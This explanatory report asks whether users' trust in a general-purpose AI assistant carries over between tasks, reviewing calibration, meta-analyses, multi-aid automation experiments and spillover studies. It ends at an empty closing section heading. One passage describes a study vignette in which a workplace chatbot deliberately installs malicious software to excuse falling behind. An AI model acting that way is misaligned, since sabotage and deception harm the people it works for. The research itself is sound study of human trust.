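# Does trust in a general-purpose AI assistant carry over from one task to another?

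## What does it mean to trust an assistant that does many kinds of work?

A general-purpose AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, takes requests in ordinary language and does many unrelated kinds of work, from editing and translation to planning, coding and answering questions about pictures. Most earlier automation did one job, such as holding an aircraft's heading or controlling a pump, and its operators could learn how well it did that job by watching it. Users of a general-purpose assistant have more to learn, because it does some kinds of work much better than others and presents all of it in the same chat window. Researchers ask whether the trust users form on one kind of request carries over to the rest, and whether it should.

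Suppose a student asks a chatbot to correct the grammar in her essay, and the corrections look right to her. She then asks the same chatbot to plan a day in a city she has never visited, and later to identify a flower in a photograph. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) opens with a similar student and reports an experiment in which 240 people worked with a simulated assistant on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images.

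The essay may give her some evidence about the other two answers, since one model produced all of them and one company trained it. But correcting a verb takes no knowledge of when a museum closes, and the model may be good at one task and bad at the other. How much she can infer from the essay is a matter of degree, and judging it requires separating several ideas that people often mix up when they talk about trust.

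### Trust and reliance

Most of this research starts from a definition by Lee and See (2004) in *Trust in Automation*, a review of how people work with automatic systems. They defined trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help her achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) still count this among the most cited definitions. They add that the question "Do people trust AI?" is incomplete, and expand it to "Trust which AI to do what?"

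The last part of that question matters most for an assistant with many functions. In the student's case, trust means a user's expectation that the assistant will do a given piece of work well enough for her to rely on it. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of the word. Everett and colleagues separate trust in a system's performance from moral trust, which concerns whether the system seems ethical and sincere. They also report that some philosophers consider trust in AI a confusion, because a program has no goodwill and people can only rely on it, as they rely on a chair. The student's problem remains even if those philosophers are right, because she can expect a good itinerary without supposing that the chatbot wishes her well.

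Reliance is a matter of behaviour. She relies on the assistant if she accepts the itinerary and books the tickets, but not if she sits down with a guidebook and plans the day herself. Lee and See place trust and reliance at different points in a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Confidence in one's own ability also makes reliance less likely.

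People's stated trust in a system can be higher or lower than their use of it suggests. Everett and colleagues describe research in which people say they trust a system and then do not use it. They also cite a cross-cultural study, not yet peer-reviewed, whose participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones but shifted their judgements about equally on the advice of either. So how often people accept an assistant's answers may not show how much they trust it. If the student accepts the itinerary unchanged, she may have been impressed by the good essay, or she may know nothing about the city and have no better plan.

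### Right on average, wrong on every task

Calibration is how closely a user's trust in a machine matches the machine's performance. Trust that exceeds the machine's capability is overtrust, which in Lee and See's account leads people to misuse the machine. Too little trust leads them not to use a machine that would help them. For a single-purpose device, calibration compares one level of trust with one level of capability. A general-purpose assistant has a separate accuracy for each kind of work, so a single comparison can hide overtrust on some tasks and too little trust on others.

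The figures below are invented. They show how many requests out of 100 the assistant handles correctly and how many each of two users expects it to.

| Kind of request | Assistant gets right | Student expects | Flatmate expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar corrections | 95 | 70 | 75 |
| Questions about photographs | 85 | 70 | 65 |
| Day plans | 30 | 70 | 10 |
| Average | 70 | 70 | 50 |

The student's estimate of 70 in 100 exactly matches the assistant's average across the three tasks, but it is 25 points too low for grammar, 15 too low for photographs and 40 too high for day plans. It matches the average only if she asks for the three kinds of help equally often. If eight of every ten requests were for day plans and one for each of the other tasks, the assistant would get 42 in 100 right, and her estimate would be too high overall.

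Her flatmate's trust is 20 points too low throughout, but it rises and falls with the assistant's accuracy, so he knows better than she does which answers most need checking. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Resolution is poor when a wide range of capability corresponds to a narrow range of trust. In the table, the assistant's accuracy and the flatmate's trust both vary by 65 points, while the student's trust does not vary at all.

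Lee and See also describe functional specificity, which is the degree to which a person trusts each part, function or mode of a machine separately rather than holding one view about the whole, as the student does. Specificity is close to resolution, but a user can have separate opinions that hardly differ. If the student had judged each task separately and settled on 72, 71 and 67, her trust would be functionally specific, but its resolution would still be very poor. She could also rank the tasks in the wrong order. Lee and See advise designers to check trust for calibration, resolution and specificity together. They think resolution and specificity are especially important when a machine's performance depends heavily on the situation, as it does for an assistant whose ability is uneven across tasks.

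### Prior belief, posterior belief and carryover

Trust of this kind changes with experience, and researchers describe the change using two terms from probability theory. A prior belief is the accuracy a user expects before seeing the assistant perform, and a posterior belief is the accuracy she expects afterwards. Biswas and colleagues asked participants for both in nearly the same words. At the start of each task, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to get the next item right. They then chose whether to answer the item themselves or let the AI answer, saw the AI's answer alongside the correct one, and gave a new rating. Each task had ten items, and the posterior after one item served as the prior for the next.

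Two people can hold the same prior with different degrees of firmness. Both might expect an assistant to answer 70% of questions correctly. One is half guessing and holds that estimate as if she had seen the assistant get seven out of ten answers right. One more correct answer would make that eight out of 11, raising her estimate to about 73%. The other has used the assistant for a year and holds his estimate as if he had counted 70 right answers out of 100. The same correct answer would make that 71 out of 101, raising his estimate to only about 70.3%. To find out how firmly participants held their priors, Biswas and colleagues asked them what they would believe if the AI's next answer were correct, and then what they would believe if it were incorrect.

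Carryover is the effect that using an assistant for one task has on a user's trust in it for another. In terms of beliefs, the student's posterior from the essay influences their prior for the itinerary. If the student would have rated their trust in the assistant's day plans at 50 without the essay, but rates it at 60 after seeing good corrections, ten points have carried over. Bad corrections could just as easily have lowered the rating.

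Lee and See's account of what trust rests on suggests how the student's impression of the assistant's grammar could affect her trust in its itineraries. People draw on what a machine has done, how it works and what its designers built it for, and they infer one of these from another. The student has seen only the assistant's performance, and only on grammar. If she concludes from it that the underlying model is sound, or that the company behind it is competent, she has formed a belief about the whole assistant, including its ability to plan a day. Whether that belief is correct for day plans depends on how much the two abilities have in common.

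### Carryover, differences between tasks and spread between products

People trust AI more for some purposes than for others, but this difference is compatible with any amount of carryover between tasks. In a survey of 48,340 people that Everett and colleagues discuss, respondents trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI or AI for managing staff. Suppose the student rates her trust at 90 for grammar and 40 for day plans. The chatbot then wrecks a paragraph of her essay, and her ratings drop to 75 and 32. She still trusts it much more for grammar, but the grammar failure has also lowered her trust in its day plans. Someone else might rate both tasks at 60 and keep the same rating for day plans whatever the chatbot did to his essays.

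Similar trust ratings on two tasks are just as unreliable a sign of carryover. Lee and See's review shows that some people are by temperament readier to trust than others. Someone who trusts readily may rate an assistant highly on grammar and on travel before trying it on either. Across a group, the two ratings would then rise and fall together even without carryover. To detect carryover, a researcher has to track how a person's experience on one task affects her trust on another, and separate that effect from her general readiness to trust.

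Trust, or distrust, can also spread from one AI product to others. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies, with 3,724 participants, on failures of AI in public services. People generalised an algorithm's failure more broadly than a human's. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports a similar result for moral judgements. In the first experiment, 720 people read about a workplace assistant, described as either a chatbot or a human. The assistant either deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, or installed ordinary software by the usual procedure. The sabotage worsened participants' moral opinion of that assistant and also of chatbot assistants, or human assistants, in general. In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, and participants judged all AIs or all humans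 instead of just assistants. One AI's misconduct still worsened their moral opinion of AIs in general, but one human's misconduct did not worsen their opinion of humans in general. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people may see AIs as more alike than humans are.

These results bear only indirectly on the student. Manoli and colleagues asked whether chatbots would act morally, and someone can think worse of a chatbot's morals without expecting it to get more dates wrong. Longoni and colleagues studied failures, but ones that damaged the reputation of other systems. Two functions of one chatbot share a model and a maker, while two agencies' algorithms may share neither, so generalizing from a failure might be partly justified within one product even if it would be rash between products. The studies do make carryover within a single assistant more plausible, since a failure that can damage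 a separate product's reputation should more easily affect trust in another use of the same product, but they don't indicate how large the effect is.

### One chat window or a panel of instruments

Whether people trust a machine as a whole or trust each of its functions separately depends partly on how the machine presents those functions. In the process-control experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller lowered operators' trust in that controller but not in similar controllers that worked independently of it. Lee and See write that how specific trust becomes depends on the operators' goals and the information they have, and that a display can direct trust towards one mode of a controller, the whole controller or a group of controllers.

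On a control panel where every instrument has its own label, reading and visible way of failing, an operator can see where one function stops and the next begins. A chat window typically has one name, one text box and one style of reply. A student who asks for grammar corrections and then a day plan gets both in the same fluent prose. She knows she has changed the subject, but she cannot see whether she has moved from something the assistant does well to something it does badly, because a wrong closing time in the plan looks the same as a right one.

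Labels also help because people can base their trust on a machine's stated purpose before it has much of a record. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people thought a television set presented as a specialist, showing only news for example, offered better content than a generalist set. An operator can learn from an instrument's label what its designers meant it to do, and infer what they did not, but the description "general-purpose assistant" sets no such limit.

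The claim that a single window weakens functional specificity is inferred from this research on displays, not from an experiment that compared the two layouts directly. Biswas and colleagues make a similar inference when they argue that putting many capabilities behind one interface encourages users to form a global impression. Their participants all used one assistant throughout, so the experiment cannot show how much the shared presentation contributed. The single window is not entirely misleading, because a chatbot's functions share a model and users have some reason to treat them as related. Independent controllers, by contrast, may have no parts in common, in which case a fault in one is no evidence about another. But nothing on the screen shows how closely the chatbot's functions are related.

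## What did studies of single-purpose automation establish?

Most research on trust in machines predates general-purpose chatbots, and its participants usually worked with a machine that had one main job. Its best-supported finding is that people trust a machine more when it performs well. Four meta-analyses summarise the evidence by averaging effects across many studies. These averages are very weak evidence about whether trust carries over from one task to another, because they could be the same either way.

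Overlapping teams wrote the four papers, and the later ones build on the first, including how it groups the causes of trust, so the papers do not independently confirm one another.

### From single studies to an average

In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) gathered 29 empirical reports from 1996 to 2010. They pooled only studies that measured trust as an outcome, reported enough statistics and had people watch or work with a physical or simulated robot. They left out studies of decision aids, programs that advise a person but do not move or act. Ten papers supplied 69 correlations, and 11 supplied 47 experimental effects.

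Studies measure trust on different scales, so a meta-analyst converts each result into a common unit called an effect size. For experiments, Hancock and colleagues used Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings vary. If people who work with a reliable robot rate their trust at 5.2 out of 7 on average, people who work with a faulty one rate it at 4.5, and the standard deviation is 1, then d is 0.7. For studies without experimental groups, they used the correlation r, which runs from −1 to +1 and measures how closely trust varies with another quantity, such as the robot's failure rate.

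The analyst then averages the effect sizes, usually giving larger studies more weight. If a study of 100 people found a d of 0.9 and a study of 300 found 0.5, weighting by the number of people would give 0.6. That figure averages over any differences between the studies, which may include the robot, the job, the participants and the wording of the trust questions. An overall figure can also combine the effects of different causes, such as a robot's error rate, its appearance and its user's personality.

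Results vary between studies partly by chance, because each study tests a limited sample of people. Hancock and colleagues calculated that chance accounted for only 5% of the variation among their correlations and 36% among their experimental effects. By the rule of thumb they cite, at least 75% would suggest that the studies were all measuring much the same effect. They warn that having so few studies can make the percentage low, but the averages probably combine different effects.

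### What the averages show

Hancock and colleagues sorted the causes of trust into three groups: the human, the robot and the environment. The human group covers a person's abilities and characteristics, such as expertise and personality. The robot group covers the robot's performance, such as how often it fails or raises a false alarm, and its attributes, such as how close it stands and how human it seems. The environment group covers teamwork and the task.

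Schaefer and colleagues (2016), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation*, extended the work from robots to automation in general. They took 164 between-group comparisons from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16 studies. Their experimental measure, g, is closely related to d and is interpreted the same way. The table compares their averages with those for robots.

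| Causes pooled | Robots 2011, correlation | Robots 2011, experiments | Automation 2016, correlation | Automation 2016, experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Human | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Machine | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Environment | 0.11 | 0.47 | too few studies | too few studies |

The machine itself has the largest effect of the three groups in every column. Within that group, Hancock and colleagues found that a robot's performance mattered more than its attributes, with correlations with trust of 0.34 and 0.03. In experiments the gap was smaller, with a d of 0.71 for performance and 0.47 for attributes. If trust ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.71 means that the average person who works with the better robot trusts it more than about 76% of the people who work with the worse one trust theirs. The performance figure comes from only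 two experiments, although their effects were close, at 0.71 and 0.74. The attributes figure comes from eight.

Two military cases that Hancock and colleagues retell fit this pattern, because in both, soldiers judged a machine by how it did a particular kind of work. One bomb-disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon and gave it promotions and Purple Hearts for its work. The US military sent an armed system called SWORD to Iraq in 2007, but soldiers never used it in the field, because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it to work safely.

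The evidence on human causes changed most between the two analyses. The experimental average of −0.02 for robots came from two studies, with effects of +0.01 and −0.88. Their unweighted average is about −0.44, so the second study had almost no weight in the published figure. Hancock and colleagues warned that so few studies could not show that human differences were unimportant. Five years later, Schaefer and colleagues found a figure of 0.49, which suggests that the warning was right.

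There is even less evidence on environmental factors, the group that includes the task. Hancock and colleagues had too few studies to separate the effects of tasks from those of teamwork, and they listed task type and task complexity among the gaps in the research. Their correlation of 0.11 is also uncertain, because they write that its margin of error includes zero, but their table gives a range from 0.02 to 0.20.

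Two more meta-analyses appeared in 2021. *Evolving Trust in Robots* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) updated the robot analysis, keeping its three groups of causes and identifying more individual causes within them. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) pooled data from 65 articles on AI and found that all three groups predicted trust. The individual causes included how reliable the AI was and how human it seemed, and some were unrelated to its performance.

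Kaplan and colleagues also compared four uses of AI: chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and algorithms with no physical form. This comparison is closer to the question of this report than anything in the earlier analyses, but it is between kinds of product. It can indicate whether trust in a chatbot has different causes from trust in a car, but not whether trust in one chatbot carries over from editing an essay to planning a trip. The chatbots in those articles also predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. In *Trust in AI*, a talk on the findings, Hancock (2021) called the rigorous research on the subject "threadbare" and named the effects of context among its most neglected areas.

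### Why the averages do not reveal carryover

Hancock and colleagues observed that researchers in the robot studies had almost always measured trust by asking people about it once, after a specific interaction. The typical participant therefore rated one machine on one task.

An experiment that measures trust only in the task people watched cannot show whether that trust carries over to another task. Suppose a warehouse robot carries boxes and counts stock. One group watches it carry boxes safely, another watches it drop them, and the groups' trust in it to carry boxes then differs by d = 0.7. The people who saw it drop boxes may have come to doubt its stock counts just as much, or their trust in the counts may not have changed. The experimenters would report 0.7 either way, because they asked only about boxes. Fifty more experiments of the same design would give a more precise estimate,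 but the average would still fit both possibilities.

Comparing studies of different jobs does not show whether trust carries over between them. Suppose people in one study rate their trust at 80 out of 100 in a carrying robot that succeeds 90% of the time. In another study, different people give 55 to a counting robot that succeeds 60% of the time. Trust seems to follow ability from job to job. But if one person had a single robot with both abilities, she might rate it 80 for carrying and 55 for counting, or settle on 68 for everything. The two studies cannot show which she would do, because carryover happens within a person and nobody in them rated both jobs. The difference between the jobs is also mixed up with differences in the robots, the participants and the questions.

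Some of the pooled studies may have varied the task. Two mention it in their titles: a 2003 thesis by Kidd on the role of presence and task in human-robot interaction, and a 2010 study by Li, Rau and Li on the effect of a robot's appearance and task. But a difference in trust between two tasks does not reveal carryover, even when the same person does both. To test for carryover, experimenters would also have to change what people experience on one task and then measure their trust on the other. In the warehouse, they would show both groups the robot carrying boxes and then ask them about the stock counts. Experiments in which operators supervise several automated aids at once come closer to this design.

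More recent reviews that cover chatbots have mostly addressed other questions. *Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis of 40 publications that appeared up to December 2024, examined how culture changes the causes of trust in AI chatbots. It found that usefulness had a stronger effect on trust in Western cultures, while a chatbot's human likeness had a stronger effect in Eastern ones. *From Tools to Agents* pooled 287 effect sizes from more than 119,000 people, but it studied acceptance of AI rather than trust. *Trust in AI chatbots* (Ng and Zhang, 2025) reviewed 40 articles without pooling their results and found that researchers defined and measured trust inconsistently, which would make any average harder to interpret.

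A meta-analysis that recorded the task in each study might show, for example, that performance matters more to trust in medical advice than to trust in travel advice, but it would still be comparing separate studies. Recording how many functions each system had could show whether people respond differently to systems with many functions, though those systems would differ from single-purpose ones in other ways too. To estimate carryover, a meta-analysis would need experiments that each measured it, and could then average those effects as Hancock and colleagues averaged theirs.

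### What still applies to a general-purpose assistant

The link between performance and trust probably holds for language-model assistants. People can see an answer turn out right or wrong and adjust what they expect of the next one, whether the machine has one function or many. Kaplan and colleagues support this with their finding that AI reliability predicted trust in a pool of studies that included chatbots. However, the older averages are a poor guide to the size of the effect because they come mostly from studies of machines that people use very differently.

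People also have to notice how well the machine is doing. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (2011), a longer report on the robot analysis for the US Army Research Laboratory, gives the example of a robot that has trouble with particular obstacles. Teammates who know this can watch it more closely on difficult ground. They can see both the ground and the robot getting stuck. But a student who asks a chatbot for a day plan may not notice a wrong opening time until she arrives at a closed museum. Until then, the wrong answer may increase her trust in the chatbot.

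Causes of trust other than performance may matter more for an assistant than they did for a robot. If a chatbot's fluent, friendly manner makes people trust it more, it could raise their trust in everything it does, including the tasks it does badly. In trust ratings, this effect could be mistaken for carryover between tasks, as could a person's general readiness to trust. This is an inference from the pooled findings, which do not separate trust by task.

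The idea that a machine's reliability is a single number does not transfer to a general-purpose assistant. An experimenter can set a target detector to be right 90% of the time, tell participants so, and compare their trust with that of people who use a detector set to 60%. An assistant has no such setting, and very different changes can produce the same overall figure. An update to the invented assistant described earlier could raise its average from 70 to 80 by raising its score on day plans from 30 to 60, or by raising photographs from 85 to 100 and day plans from 30 to 45. The two updates would look identical in an experiment that recorded only overall reliability. But a user whose trust had been accurate before the update would need to raise her expectations of day plans by 30 points in the first case and by 15 in the second.

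## Do people trust several automated aids separately or as one system?

When one of several automated aids fails, people often lose some trust in the others too, though not always. In one experiment, some people came to trust the other aids more. Researchers have studied this with simulated factories, aircraft gauges, drones and a smart home. In most of these experiments the aids worked independently, so the experimenters could make one fail and see whether people's trust in the rest changed.

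### A simulated pasteurisation plant

Lee and Moray's process-control experiments (1992, 1994), which Lee and See review, put people in charge of a simulated pasteurisation plant. According to *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022), the plant had three subsystems, and operators could run each one by hand or leave it to the automation. One subsystem sometimes failed to perform an action, while the other two worked perfectly. Operators' trust in one subsystem could change without affecting their trust in the others.

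Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, ran two experiments with a similar task and found that operators who came to distrust one function of an automatic component also lost trust in another function of the same component, but not in independent components or other systems. Operators were quick to notice faults, and any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even if it had no effect on the system's overall performance.

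The older result most relevant to a chatbot is that people's trust in one function of a component affects their trust in its other functions, because a chatbot's grammar corrections and travel plans come from one model. If a pump's controller displays the wrong flow rate, an operator may reasonably suspect that it is also setting the wrong rate, since a single fault could cause both errors.

No one seems to have repeated that part of the study. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, followed Muir and Moray's procedure with undergraduates, but they tested a different claim, that operators' trust in a machine is based first on faith, then on the machine's dependability, and then on its predictability. FORRT's entry on *Trust in automation. Part II*, in an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as a failure. That is a reason to be cautious about the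 original study, though it isn't direct evidence on whether distrust spreads between functions.

### Two accounts, and the ground between them

Later researchers framed the question as a choice between two competing accounts. In component-specific trust, which is close to Lee and See's functional specificity, a person bases her trust in each aid on that aid's own record. In system-wide trust, she treats the aids as one unit, so an unreliable aid lowers her trust in the reliable ones.

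Researchers sometimes define system-wide trust differently. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, describe people combining their experience of all the aids into one estimate of the whole system's reliability. Lopez and colleagues use the term for any effect, however slight, that one aid's performance has on trust in another.

Suppose one aid is right 100% of the time and another 70%. Someone who judges them separately and accurately would rate them at 100 and 70, and someone who merges them completely would give both 85. A third person might give them 95 and 75. She can tell the aids apart quite well, but under the looser definition she too has system-wide trust. A simple formula covers all three people:

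trust in an aid = (1 − w) × the aid's own record + w × the average record of all the aids

The weight w is 0 for the person who trusts each aid separately, 1 for the person who trusts them as one system, and one third for the person in between. Under the looser definition, evidence of system-wide trust shows only that w is greater than 0.

### Gauges with one bad aid

Keller and Rice tested the two accounts with 36 participants, who simulated flying an unmanned aircraft by steering a marker to keep it on a moving target. At the same time, participants monitored two gauges, each with an automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. According to Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, an aid could be 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, depending on the condition, and participants could agree with it or ignore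 it. Participants seemed to form one estimate for both aids, which fits system-wide trust.

Rice and colleagues note that the sample was small and came from one university, and that with only two gauges the unreliable aid made up half the system. The tracking task may also have left participants too little attention to follow each aid's record separately. Rice and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment by Rice and Geels that dealt with some of these problems. It had no tracking task and used four gauges, three with perfect aids and one with an imperfect aid that missed failures instead of raising false alarms. Trust still followed the system-wide pattern.

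Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, also used four gauges, with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. Participants performed better overall when they had information and feedback about the aids, but how often they agreed with each aid still followed a largely system-wide pattern.

In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) doubled the number of gauges to eight. One aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect. For some participants the bad aid raised false alarms, and for others it missed real failures. The experimenters measured compliance (acting when an aid reports a failure) and reliance in the narrow sense of leaving a gauge alone when its aid reports nothing. Both kinds of error affected how participants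 treated the seven perfect aids, and false alarms had the larger effect on both measures. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark reported the same pattern in another 2013 paper with the same design. The two papers share two authors and may describe the same data.

False alarms may spread distrust further than misses do because they are harder to overlook. After a false alarm, the participant checks the gauge and finds nothing wrong, whereas nothing draws her attention to a failure that the aid has missed. A chatbot's factual errors are more like misses, since nothing draws the user's attention to them.

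If people judge several aids entirely as one system, a bad aid should reduce their trust in the others less when there are more good ones. If one aid is 75% reliable and another is perfect, their average reliability is 87.5%. If one of eight aids is 70% reliable and the rest are perfect, the average is 96.25%, and a person who judged every aid by that average would trust each perfect one almost fully. Distrust still spread among eight aids, which suggests that participants either gave the bad aid more than its share of weight or changed their behaviour in response to a very small loss of trust.

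This spread hurts performance. Lopez and colleagues cite a flight-simulation study by Bean, Rice and Keller in which people who treated the aids as one system performed worse with every aid, however reliable it was. In other studies, people responded more slowly and spent more time checking aids that did not need checking.

### An oxygen mask and a fuel light

Distrust can also spread between devices when people only imagine them at work. Rice and colleagues asked 94 Americans to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake and the pilot explained that there was no emergency. A comparison group imagined the same flight without the failure. Everyone rated their trust in the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the seat's video monitor from −3 to +3. In another study, 120 people imagined a rental car, with or without a faulty low-fuel light, and rated their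 trust in the light, the cruise control, the backup camera, the power steering and the antilock brakes.

People who read about a failure trusted the devices less. Reading about a failure accounted for 37% of the variation in people's average trust in the five devices on the plane, and 33% in the car. These effects are large, but they overstate how far distrust spread to the other four devices, because the averages include the one that failed.

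Rice and colleagues also examined who was most likely to lose trust in the working devices. The flight study tested a dozen characteristics, including age, income, education and fear of flying. The only one that predicted the loss was how negatively people said they felt when automated devices fail. It accounted for 21% of the variation in lost trust on the plane and 18% in the car. But participants answered the question about their feelings after reading about the failure, which could have influenced their answers.

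These passengers had better reasons to generalise than the people watching gauges. They knew nothing about the autopilot's record, and one airline maintains both the autopilot and the masks, so a fault in the masks could indicate poor maintenance. Participants in the gauge experiments could see that the perfect aids were correct.

### One voice or four

Making aids look different did not lead people to trust them separately in an experiment by Kluck and colleagues, which Lopez and colleagues review. Participants identified targets with the help of four drones, which either looked similar or differed in colour, size and wing shape. In both cases, participants trusted the drones as one system. Walliser and colleagues gave people feedback on each component's performance. Participants then trusted the components to different degrees, but an unreliable one still lowered their trust in the others.

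Lopez and colleagues had 82 students use a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms of a house. For each room, the students could move a slider themselves or leave the job to a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had a different assistant, with its own name and voice, for each room. The lights in all four rooms worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. For the next 48, the living-room lights worked only 60% of the time, while the others still worked perfectly. After each phase, the students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100.

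| Average trust | After 12 perfect trials | After 48 trials with a faulty living room |
|---|---|---|
| One voice, living room | 47 | 21 |
| One voice, other three rooms | 46 | 65 |
| Four voices, living room | 45 | 24 |
| Four voices, other three rooms | 45 | 42 |

With four voices, trust clearly fell only for the living room, which is the component-specific pattern. The small drop for the other rooms could have been due to chance. With one voice, trust changed for every room, which Lopez and colleagues interpret as system-wide trust. But trust in the three reliable rooms rose by 19 points, whereas an unreliable gauge lowers trust in its neighbours. The students may have compared the rooms, so that the bedroom lights looked better once the living-room lights began to fail. Lopez and colleagues had not expected the rise, but they cite an earlier study by Ross in which people trusted a reliable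 aid more when it was paired with an unreliable one.

They also consider a simpler explanation, that the students' trust in perfect automation started below 50 and rose because they may have learned over 48 more trials how good the other three rooms were. The experiment cannot rule this out because it had no group for whom all four rooms stayed reliable. But learning alone does not explain why the students with four voices did not also gain trust over the same number of trials.

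On these figures, the students with one voice were better judges of the system. The living room was 40 points less reliable than the other rooms, and they trusted it 44 points less. The students with four voices trusted it only 18 points less, so the group with component-specific trust had the poorer resolution. A failure in one part of a system can therefore help a person judge the other parts more accurately.

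The students' behaviour is harder to interpret. Those with one voice used the automation for the three reliable rooms on 34% of trials at first and 51% later, while those with four voices used it on 36% and then 35%. The trust ratings showed a similar pattern, but the difference in use between the groups was not statistically significant, and Lopez and colleagues conclude that the number of voices did not affect use. With 41 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

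Whether people treat several aids as one system may depend on more than appearance or voice. *System-Wide Trust* (2022), which repeated and extended a 2019 study by Mehta and colleagues, asked participants how much they trusted six human crew members and six automated components, and how similar and functionally related these seemed. Both judgements predicted how much trust differed between the conditions, but they overlapped so heavily that it is hard to tell which mattered more. Different people took part in each condition, so the study did not track how any one person's trust changed.

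### Why the experiments disagree

Lopez and colleagues suggest that time and pressure help explain the mixed results. Lee and Moray's operators, who kept their trust separate, worked with the plant over several days. Most of the experiments that found system-wide trust were much shorter, and many added time limits, a difficult main task or a second task. People under such pressure may have to accept or reject the automation as a whole. The smart-home students, by contrast, worked at their own pace on an easy task.

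People also differ in how their trust in one automated teammate affects their trust in another. In *System-Wide Trust (SWT) Versus Component-Specific Trust (CST) in Multi-Agent Human–Agent Teams*, Chung and Yang (2026) found that some people showed assimilation, meaning that their trust in one teammate moved towards their trust in the other. Some showed contrast, meaning that it moved away, as may have happened with the smart-home students with one voice, and some showed no bias. Assimilation was more common than contrast.

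Averages can hide this variety. If a failure lowers half the participants' trust in a working aid by ten points and raises the other half's by ten, the average does not change. An experimenter who looks only at the average will then conclude that everyone judges the aids separately.

### From separate gauges to one chatbot

The gauge experiments show that people generalise even when they have no good reason to. The experimenters set each aid's reliability separately, so one aid's error was no evidence about the others, and participants could have learned this by watching. A chatbot's users have more reason to generalise than these participants. In Muir and Moray's experiments, distrust spread only within a single component.

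The comparison is weaker in other respects. All the aids in a gauge experiment do the same job side by side, and a busy participant may forget which one made the mistake. The student from earlier in this report is unlikely to confuse a grammar correction with a day plan, so she may find it easier to keep separate opinions of them, even though they come from one assistant. She is also under less pressure than someone flying a simulated aircraft.

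Participants in these experiments also found out about failures more easily than a chatbot's users do. When the smart-home assistant failed, it reported the failure and named the living room as the location. We can't learn much from these experiments about how trust spreads after success, because they mostly tested what happens when one aid fails and the others work perfectly.

### From one AI product to others

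Distrust of one AI product can also spread to others, as the earlier studies of public services and workplace sabotage showed. Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, call this a spillover effect and ask whether seeing one algorithm perform badly puts people off unrelated ones. Longoni and colleagues studied algorithms that did the same job in different places. Their participants estimated how likely a second algorithm was to fail, rather than assigning blame.

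In one of their studies, people read a news article about Arkansas wrongly cutting a disabled woman's hours of home care. The article attributed the error to either an algorithm or a person. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm or a person doing the same job in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person (d = 0.36). The gap was about the same size in a similar study of people who worked or had trained in technology.

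Nobody in that study read about a case without a failure, so the gap may have arisen because participants already expected more errors from algorithms. In a later study, Longoni and colleagues told all participants that 35% to 40% of unemployment benefit calculations were inaccurate, and the gap remained (d = 0.55). Participants also thought the algorithms were more alike than the human officials were, and this belief statistically accounted for most of the gap. When another study described the failed algorithm as one of a varied group, the gap disappeared. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026), which reports four experiments on the same asymmetry, instead attributes it to people's belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes.

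Distrust of one assistant usually spreads only partly to others. Manoli and colleagues asked people how likely an assistant was to act immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7. Sabotage by a chatbot raised the average rating for that chatbot by 1.90 points and the average for chatbot assistants in general by 1.19, or about 63% as much. When the assistant had a name and the broader group was all AIs, the increases were 2.79 and 1.10, or about 39% as much for the group. The proportions might be quite different for competence.

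The effects of ordinary experience with a chatbot seem to spread less than those of a dramatic failure. In *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment they ran in April 2023, when many people had never used a chatbot. Some of the 220 participants had a short conversation with one based on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The conversation made people less afraid of the chatbot and more realistic about its abilities. They also became less afraid of AI in familiar, concrete uses such as medicine, but not in more abstract or speculative ones, and their hopes for what AI might do for society did not change. Schmidt and colleagues measured fear and hope, not expected accuracy, and a person can stop fearing medical AI without expecting its diagnoses to be more accurate.

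## Does trust in a chatbot carry over from one task to an unrelated one?

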